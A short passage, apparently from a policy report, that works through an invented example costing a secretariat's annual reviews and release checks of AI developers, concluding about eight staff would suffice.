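Combining the two would be affordable. In an invented example, five developers each have a full review once a year, which takes six people six weeks. Each also makes four major releases a year, and each release leads to a two-week check by three people:

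| Type of review | Reviews a year | Staff-weeks for each | Total staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review | 5 | 36 | 180 |
| Release check | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 25 | | 300 |

If each person works 44 weeks a year, this comes to about seven full-time staff. A serious incident might need another 40 staff-weeks at short notice, so the secretariat should employ at least eight people and keep a list of others it can borrow. Even if the workload were three times as large, the cost would be trivial for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Impartial experts would still be hard to find.
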